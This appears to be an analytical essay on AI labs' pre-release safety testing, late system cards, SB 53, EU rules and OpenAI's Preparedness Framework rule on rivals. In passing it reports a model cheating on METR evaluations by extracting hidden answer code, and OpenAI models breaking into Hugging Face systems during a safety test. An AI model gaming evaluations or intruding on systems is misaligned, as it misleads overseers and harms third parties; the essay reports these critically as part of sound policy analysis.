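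Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release but denied that it determined the date. The company had worked on the model for many months, and some customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo. OpenAI could still have released the finished model earlier than planned, and Google's progress could have affected the schedule before the code red. OpenAI had also declared code reds before. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the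 company used the term to make employees concentrate on a single goal.

There is stronger evidence that OpenAI was under competitive pressure when it released GPT-5.2 than after R1, but weaker evidence that it became less careful. The employees who reportedly wanted a delay were hoping to improve the product, and none of these accounts includes a complaint about safety testing. OpenAI sped up the release at least partly by postponing its advertising business, which is consistent with low pass-through. Simo also said that the model was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure, but her examples were self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot, which are not among the severe risks that safety frameworks address.

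### Testing time in 2026

Complaints about short testing continued in the summer of 2026 and were no longer only about OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that some outside testers had far less time with new models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to a model and quickly reached its usage limits. This undermines the argument that automation allows shorter testing, since evaluators can't run an automated test overnight if they aren't allowed to send enough requests. Tests had also become more expensive, because harder tasks use more computing power.

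In these reports, the largest drop in testing time seems to have come between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and testing periods have mostly stayed short since then rather than steadily shrinking. Testers described having about a week to test GPT-4o in 2024, days for o3 in 2025, and days again for some models in 2026.

But the same amount of testing time now gives less certainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which was better access than METR had received for GPT-4.5. But the model often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The score was hard to interpret because it depended so much on how METR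 found and treated the cheating. Someone has to inspect suspicious runs and decide what counts, so this is another case where automated testing creates work for people. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Outside testers may have more complaints than they make public. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The lack of public complaints about GPT-5.2 is therefore only weak evidence that its testers had enough time.

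Some evaluators now think the weeks before a release are the wrong period to focus on. In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argued that a model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests, long before the public has access. If he is right, even a long period of outside testing before each launch could start too late.

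OpenAI has since begun to involve outsiders earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. With this access, they might not be limited to the short period before each release, although the first assessments are pilots.

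Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made that pledge after Anthropic promised the same thing, so in this case a competitor's announcement led OpenAI to promise more scrutiny of its models.

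## Models launched before their safety reports

Most outsiders can't test a model before its release and have to rely on its system card. In 2025 several companies launched models without one. These cases are easier to establish than shortened testing because the dates are public.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as state of the art on many benchmarks. The AI newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement didn't mention safety, although by many accounts the model was now the best in the world. Google published no model card. TIME reported that within days Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, to get it "into more people's hands asap".

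On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report had to wait because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. She said the company releases such models in a limited way, uses feedback to improve them, and publishes a card when the finished version is ready. She also said Google had already run its safety tests. But Google had just given the model to everyone who wanted it, which weakens her claim that the release was "limited".

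Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025, 22 days after launching the model. By then it was calling the model a "preview". The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the same day with a report of more than 31 pages, including 16 on severe risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

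On April 28, Google added a 17-page document that described particular evaluations and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. Outsiders got this finding, probably the one that mattered most to them, 34 days after the launch. A longer technical report followed in late June. Google said it would publish one such report per model family, so Bankston worried that specialized versions, such as one tuned for cybersecurity, might never get their own.

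Sixty members of the UK Parliament, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. They did so in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on August 29. As Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

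Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but it had given the institute access only after March 25. Google's two statements are compatible if it counts the months between the experimental release and the final version as part of development, although people were already using the model then. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google had also given the institute earlier Gemini models. If it did so before those models launched, its handling of the 2025 model was less careful.

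By Google's own benchmark claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro was powerful enough that the White House commitments required a report, and those commitments make no exception for experimental releases. But neither they nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline, so Google could publish its report weeks after launch and still call the accusation that it broke its promises "inaccurate". The lawmakers had a better case on outside testing. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models. Journalists asked Google about this in early April, but it didn't give a clear answer about the institute until late August. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* similarly accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the one on outside involvement.

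### Other launches in 2025 and 2026

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten other launches. Many of them are included because they drew complaints, so the table can't show how common late reports are.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Company's reason for a late or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | 22 days later | None reported; OpenAI said it had tested rigorously |
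| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Short card on April 16, details on April 28 | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | Same day | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by August 29, according to TIME | None reported; xAI said it had tested internally |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Same day | |
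| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Early February 2026 | With the model | |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Beta on February 17, 2026 | Dated April 7 | None reported |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 9, 2026 | Dated the same day | |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 9, 2026 | Reportedly missing at launch | None reported |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 12, 2026 | Dated the same day | |

OpenAI published safety reports on time for its most capable general models, but not for deep research. When Transformer asked about deep research before the report came out, OpenAI provided some information about its safety testing. This suggests that it had run at least some tests and was only late in publishing them.

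For GPT-4.1, OpenAI argued that no report was necessary because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This argument is consistent with the White House commitments, but it is weaker as a safety argument. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A company with several strong models could use the same argument to publish safety reports for only the best of them.

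xAI has the longest gaps in the table. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card and had given no details of the internal tests it said it had run. Its practice in 2026 is harder to judge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, which is a clear improvement on publishing nothing. But it is dated 49 days after the beta launch date given in *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, an article on a minor news site.

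Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 launched without a model card. (SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the company now also uses the name SpaceXAI.) A card for Grok 4.5 now exists, and xAI states in it that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The same trade site reported in Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that Grok 4.6 also lacked a card, but xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch. Either the site missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests, so the claim about Grok 4.5 is uncertain too. Five days after Grok 4.6 launched, xAI revised its card to correct several results, including those on hacking and self-harm.

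Meta's safety reporting, by contrast, became more thorough. In April 2025 Meta published a card for Llama 4 that critics found as thin as Google's. Fifteen months later, Meta (2026) produced a full evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, dated the day of the launch. In it, Meta disclosed that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in some areas before safeguards were applied, and argued that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough to justify the release. Meta published the report on launch day even though it was trying to catch up with its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard.

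### What a late report costs outsiders

Until a company publishes a model's safety report, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to a capability threshold. This mattered in March 2025 because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Transformer pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, and that nobody outside Google could tell whether it also posed more of that risk.

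A system card lets other researchers check the company's reasoning. They may notice that a test was too easy, or that the company tested a different version of the model from the one it released. If they find such a problem on the first day, the company can restrict access with fairly little disruption. After a month, customers have built products on the model, so the company has more to lose by withdrawing it, and journalists and officials have probably moved on to the next launch.

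If a company has to publish the safety report with the model, its staff must also finish the analysis before launch, when an unfavorable result can still change the decision to release. A team that writes the report after launch is explaining a decision managers have already made.

None of this shows whether Google did its tests. Bankston offered two explanations for the sparse Gemini card: Google might not have finished testing, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the full release. Google's statements support the second explanation, and the evaluations it published on April 28 are consistent with either. There was some reason for doubt, since Wired had reported in March that Google rushed product testing to ship faster and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns, although Google had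 also added new roles to its trust and safety teams. Transformer discussed the Wired article alongside the missing card, but the article is evidence about Google's general habits and doesn't show that Google skipped any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A report published on time doesn't show that a company tested carefully, either. OpenAI published o3's report on time despite the complaints about rushed testing. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for longer than OpenAI tested o3 and still have looked worse judged by report dates. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* points out that the companies control the documents that describe their own systems. The date of a report is therefore a good measure of how a company treats the public but only a rough measure of how carefully it tests.

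### Did competition cause the delays?

In the same interview with TechCrunch in April 2025, Doshi said that Google had deliberately sped up its model launches to keep pace with a fast-changing AI industry. But the reason she gave for the missing card was that the model was experimental. Frequent launches would make it harder for the people who write safety reports to keep up, so the pace and the missing card are probably related, but Google didn't say so.

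There is even less evidence that competition played a role in the other cases. OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 report did not involve rivals. In their known statements, OpenAI did not blame competition for the missing deep research report, and xAI did not blame it for the missing Grok 4 report. The available accounts of xAI's 2026 launches don't cite competition either. Outside critics made the connection. Bankston described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and best. Both are informed observers, but neither claimed to know how these companies made their decisions.

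OpenAI published some safety reports on time even when it was under pressure from competitors, which counts against a simple version of this theory. It released o3 with a system card three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, when it had strong reason to hurry. It also published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was part of an attempt to regain its lead in AI coding. Publishing a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a launch, so a company in a hurry can usually publish one if its managers think it important.

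A change in US politics may also explain the lapses of early 2025. The companies had made their 2023 promises to the Biden administration. By the time Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that governments should put growth-friendly AI policies first. Nolan and Kahn suggest that these changes, together with the rivalry among the companies, may have led some to retreat from their commitments. Managers who no longer expected the government to object had less reason to delay a launch until a safety report was ready, whether or not a rival was close behind.

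### From promise to legal duty

California was the first to turn the promise into a deadline. It enacted a law known as SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect the following January. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, or at the same time. The same rule covers a substantially modified version of an old one. If the company had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarize:

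- its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework.

The company can put all of this in its system card, and it can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

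These rules would have weakened most of the excuses of 2025. OpenAI couldn't have avoided the duty by pointing to a better model of its own, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. (OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the limit.) Google would have had to disclose how far outsiders were involved, though not necessarily their names. It is less clear whether the "experimental" label would still have worked as an excuse. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to use counts as deploying it, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said it wanted feedback to improve Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would be hard to argue that this was the main reason for giving the model to hundreds of millions of people. A small beta test might qualify for the exception.

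The European Union's rules are stricter in some ways but give the public less information. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a Code of Practice completed in July 2025 or in another way. Under the Code, a company whose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on the market. This report involves much more than a typical system card. According to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the company must justify its decision to proceed, describe the access it gave to outside evaluators and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

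The Code lets a company submit its report up to 15 business days late if it hands over an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. That is about three weeks, almost exactly the time Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Code, though, the regulator would have the company's reasons for the release in the meantime. The public might not see them, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

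Companies' duties under EU law began on August 2, 2025, for new models, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The laws seem to have affected what companies publish. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on December 30, two days before the new year, and declared that it complied with SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This is evidence that regulation can increase disclosure even when competition is as intense as ever. But the institute also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth",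 since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

If xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a report, it might have breached SB 53, but the lack of a model card alone wouldn't prove a breach. The law doesn't require a document with that name, and xAI could have published the necessary information elsewhere on its website. For Grok 4.20, it would also matter legally how many people could use the beta and for what purpose.

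### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early accusation under SB 53 concerned a model whose safety report was on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help cause significant damage through cyberattacks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed OpenAI had broken its own framework. SB 53 requires large companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

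The framework calls for special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model with high cyber abilities could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

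OpenAI's interpretation is a reasonable rule, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to go out of control. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI announced the interpretation along with the model that benefited from it instead of amending the framework first. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

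Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's cyber rating within days of the launch only because OpenAI had published the rating and the reasoning behind it when it released the model. They couldn't have made a comparable complaint about Grok 4 in July 2025, because they had nothing to compare with xAI's promises. So a company that publishes on time may attract more accusations than one that publishes late, and the number of complaints would be a poor measure of how careful a company is.

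Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and a spokesperson declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework, so a single fine could never exceed 0.2 percent of a company's yearly revenue. Bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent for a company that expects to gain much more than the fine by launching a few weeks earlier.

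## OpenAI's 2025 rule on rivals that lack safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, also states in advance when another company's conduct could change OpenAI's own requirements. In the cases so far, companies rarely admitted that a rival had affected their safety decisions. OpenAI published the rule in version 2 of the framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3.

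OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for example by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to release a High model only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have such safeguards for a Critical model during development as well.

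### What the rule allows

Section 4.3 of the framework applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
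- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this claim.

Under these limits, a rival's carelessly released biology model doesn't justify weaker safeguards against hacking. Nor does a rival that is close behind, or even ahead, justify weaker safeguards if its own are comparable. The rule covers only safeguards, so OpenAI couldn't use it to justify shorter testing. A paper that helps trailing companies train better models can't trigger the rule until someone builds a dangerous model and fails to safeguard it.

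However, the trigger is broader than it needs to be, because it includes systems that a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, mentions only releases. Outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so it weakens the case for OpenAI's safeguards much less than a released one does. OpenAI would also find it very hard to learn how well a competitor protects such a model.

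OpenAI doesn't explain how it would confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. This would be fairly easy for an open-weight model, since OpenAI could download it and test whether it refuses dangerous requests. With a closed model, OpenAI could try the same requests through the public product, but refusals are only one kind of safeguard. The framework's examples include monitoring users, banning accounts and giving the most dangerous abilities only to trusted customers. Outsiders see little of this, so they could easily mistake a well-monitored model for an unprotected one.

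Rivals can't change whether OpenAI's model counts as High in biology. The framework compares the help a model gives beginners with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. If five other companies released models that could help make a biological weapon, OpenAI's model would still be over the threshold, and OpenAI could weaken only the safeguards that the threshold requires. This fixed comparison is one of the framework's better features, because a threshold based on the latest rival models would rise with every release.

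The rule is less precise about which safeguards it covers. The framework separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, which might cause severe harm on its own. Marginal risk is no reason to weaken the second kind, but section 4.3 doesn't distinguish between the two, so OpenAI would have to rely on the condition about overall risk to avoid weakening safeguards against misalignment.

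### Rivals as part of the baseline

Under Section 4.2, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, also takes rivals' models into account when it judges whether the safeguards for each release are good enough. It considers how capable OpenAI's model is, how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group assesses that baseline by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

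OpenAI doesn't explain how a higher baseline should affect the decision. The most natural reading is that the group can accept more risk from a new model when similar models are already available, since OpenAI's list of changes from the previous version describes a focus on marginal risk that takes account of other systems on the market. But a higher baseline could also be a reason for stricter safeguards, for instance if attackers could combine two companies' models to do something neither allows alone.

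If so, OpenAI has two ways to respond to a careless rival. Under section 4.3, it can lower the required level of safeguards, but it must acknowledge this publicly. Under section 4.2, the requirement stays the same, but the group may be more easily satisfied that a model meets it. The group can make that judgment without rigorous confirmation, an announcement that a rival played a part, or proof that OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than the rival's. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal that the baseline mattered, but it can summarize or redact what it publishes.

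Looking only for public adjustments could therefore miss the more common way rivals affect OpenAI's decisions. There is no evidence that the baseline has ever been the deciding factor in a release, but outsiders would have trouble finding any.

### How repeated comparison could lower standards

OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Whether the requirement would work depends on how well each company knows the other's safeguards.

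Suppose companies A and B sell equally capable models and both follow OpenAI's rule. Out of every 100 dangerous requests, A blocks 98 and B blocks 96. If each knows the other's figure exactly, A can lower its safeguards until it blocks 97. B can't lower its own because it is already less protective than A, so the process stops after one small step.

Now suppose neither company can see the other's monitoring, so each underestimates the other by three requests. Each still aims to stay one request above its estimate of the other.

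| Step | Company that adjusts | Rival really blocks | Company's estimate | Company's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| 2 | B | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| 3 | A | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| 4 | B | 90 | 87 | 88 |

At the start, A let through 2 dangerous requests in 100 and B let through 4. After four steps, A lets through 10 and B lets through 12, and each company believes it is the more careful one. The error doesn't have to be deliberate, although a company that wants to save money on safeguards has a reason to underestimate its rival's.

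Standards can also fall without any such error if companies use only the baseline comparison in section 4.2, which doesn't require them to stay ahead of anyone. If the chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 1 percent a year, and each company accepts an increase of a tenth of a percentage point as too small to matter, ten such decisions double the chance. None of the ten would look dangerous if each company compared its decision only with the situation its rival had just created.

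Strict enforcement of section 4.3 would prevent most of this. Rigorous confirmation would correct the underestimates in the table, and so would the promise to share information if rivals made it too. The condition about overall risk would stop the gradual increase if OpenAI measured risk from a fixed starting point and counted all earlier adjustments, but the text doesn't require OpenAI to do either. OpenAI already uses a fixed starting point for its biology threshold, the tools of 2021, and could do the same for safeguards.

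Public notice wouldn't stop the decline directly, but journalists and regulators could count the steps and object. But when OpenAI announces that it has lowered its safeguards, every competitor with a similar rule also learns that it may now be able to lower its own.

The requirement to be more protective than a rival constrains OpenAI least when the rival has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could remove most of its own safeguards and still be more protective than the open-weight GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hazardous tasks. In such a case, how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards depends almost entirely on its own assessment of the overall risk.

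### Who judges the conditions

OpenAI makes that assessment itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. A board safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

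In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that the framework demands no safety measures and allows the chief executive to release systems with dangerous abilities, "especially if other AI developers do so".

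Their standard is hard for any voluntary policy to meet, because they count a measure as demanded only if nobody can get around it, and they stress that the framework is physically just a PDF file. They may also give too little weight to the board's power to reverse decisions. But they are right that OpenAI can lower a safeguard without outside approval.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI tied for the highest score on board oversight, with 90 percent. It scored zero on internal audit and 50 percent on external review, because it provides for outside tests of its safeguards and security but doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows the framework. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how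 much risk it would tolerate. Without such a definition, no one can show that OpenAI misjudged whether an adjustment "meaningfully" increases risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted online, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meets its own standard, they will also struggle to check a claim that it is more protective than a rival.

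California might have filled this gap by enforcing the Preparedness Framework under SB 53, but in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under that law. The new document describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law requires. This makes it less clear that California could penalize OpenAI for, say, lowering a safeguard without the public notice promised in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework.

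The newer document may still limit what OpenAI can do. Under its rules on safeguards, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, with no exception for when rivals are careless. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it lists market analyses and lessons from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments.

### The criticism and OpenAI's defense

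The rule drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in a statement to Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding ...". He was criticizing the whole industry's attempt to build AI smarter than humans, and he didn't discuss the rule's conditions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, responded more directly to the rule, saying it showed that nothing the companies say about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs their decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

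Marcus is right that the rule makes a safety commitment depend on competitors. But a company that simply wanted to follow the market would have had little reason to add conditions and a duty to tell the public. OpenAI could have said nothing and rewritten the framework when a rival put pressure on it. Some of the criticism also seems to rest on a shortened version of the rule. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, but they left out the confirmation and all three conditions.

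Other experts had mixed views of the new framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because it no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of every model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found it useful that companies explain their practices, but worried that they were changing their standards just as their models were becoming more dangerous.

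In section 4.3, OpenAI defends the rule on the grounds of marginal risk, arguing that a rival's unprotected system could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If an attacker can download a model that gives equally good instructions, a refusal from ChatGPT may delay the attacker by only a few hours. The same safeguard may block thousands of biologists and security engineers who have legitimate questions.

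In a later plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI adds that advanced abilities spread quickly and are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. This somewhat supports the defense of the rule, since a safeguard that prevents misuse for only six months may not seem worthwhile afterward. But it is also a reason to keep the safeguard during those months, when defenders can use the newest model to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar.

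The defense works best when the rival's model is as good as OpenAI's, easy to use and impossible to withdraw. These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's trigger. Each threshold covers a wide range of ability, so a rival's model could cross the High threshold and still be much less useful to an attacker than OpenAI's newest one. If OpenAI then lowered its safeguards to match the rival's, it would add considerable risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI again judges for itself whether the condition is met.

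### The release of gpt-oss

The closest practical test of this reasoning came four months later, on August 5, 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman's comments after DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the release was partly a response to competition. By releasing the models, OpenAI also gave up most safeguards, including monitoring and bans.

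Altman postponed the release twice. In June 2025 he said the researchers had achieved something unexpected that needed more time, a reason that doesn't suggest a safety problem. In July, with the launch due the following week, he announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. The models appeared about three weeks later than planned. This delay was modest, but OpenAI accepted it when Chinese companies already offered the leading open models.

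OpenAI had dropped fine-tuning tests for most models, as Adler complained, but the framework still required these unusually demanding tests for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

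Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the High threshold in both areas. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They found that it might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but didn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, other open models came close to the specially trained version on most of the biology tests without any such training.

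That last comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, since a real attacker could have trained the rival models too. The comparison with o3 is weaker than it looks because some outside testers had only days to examine o3. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it may have set the limit for gpt-oss too high. The study also measures what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in a limited time with 2025 methods, but people will be able to train these weights with better methods for years.

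OpenAI did not use section 4.3 to release gpt-oss. The rule allows weaker safeguards for models at the High level, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below that level, so there was no safeguard requirement to relax. Its comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models still followed the logic of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. The comparison supported the decision to release, but the finding that gpt-oss was below the High threshold mattered more.

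This is also a real example of the small steps described above. Each new open model can be slightly more capable than the last without substantially advancing what is available, and the next developer can then compare its model with a higher baseline. OpenAI's fixed threshold limits this process. If the specially trained gpt-oss had reached High, the company would have needed safeguards that are almost impossible to maintain on a model anyone can modify. It could then have released the weights only to a small group or by using section 4.3.

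### Similar wording at Google DeepMind and Meta

Before OpenAI introduced its rule, Google DeepMind had said that its own use of safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and argued that they would protect society only if all relevant companies provided similar protection.

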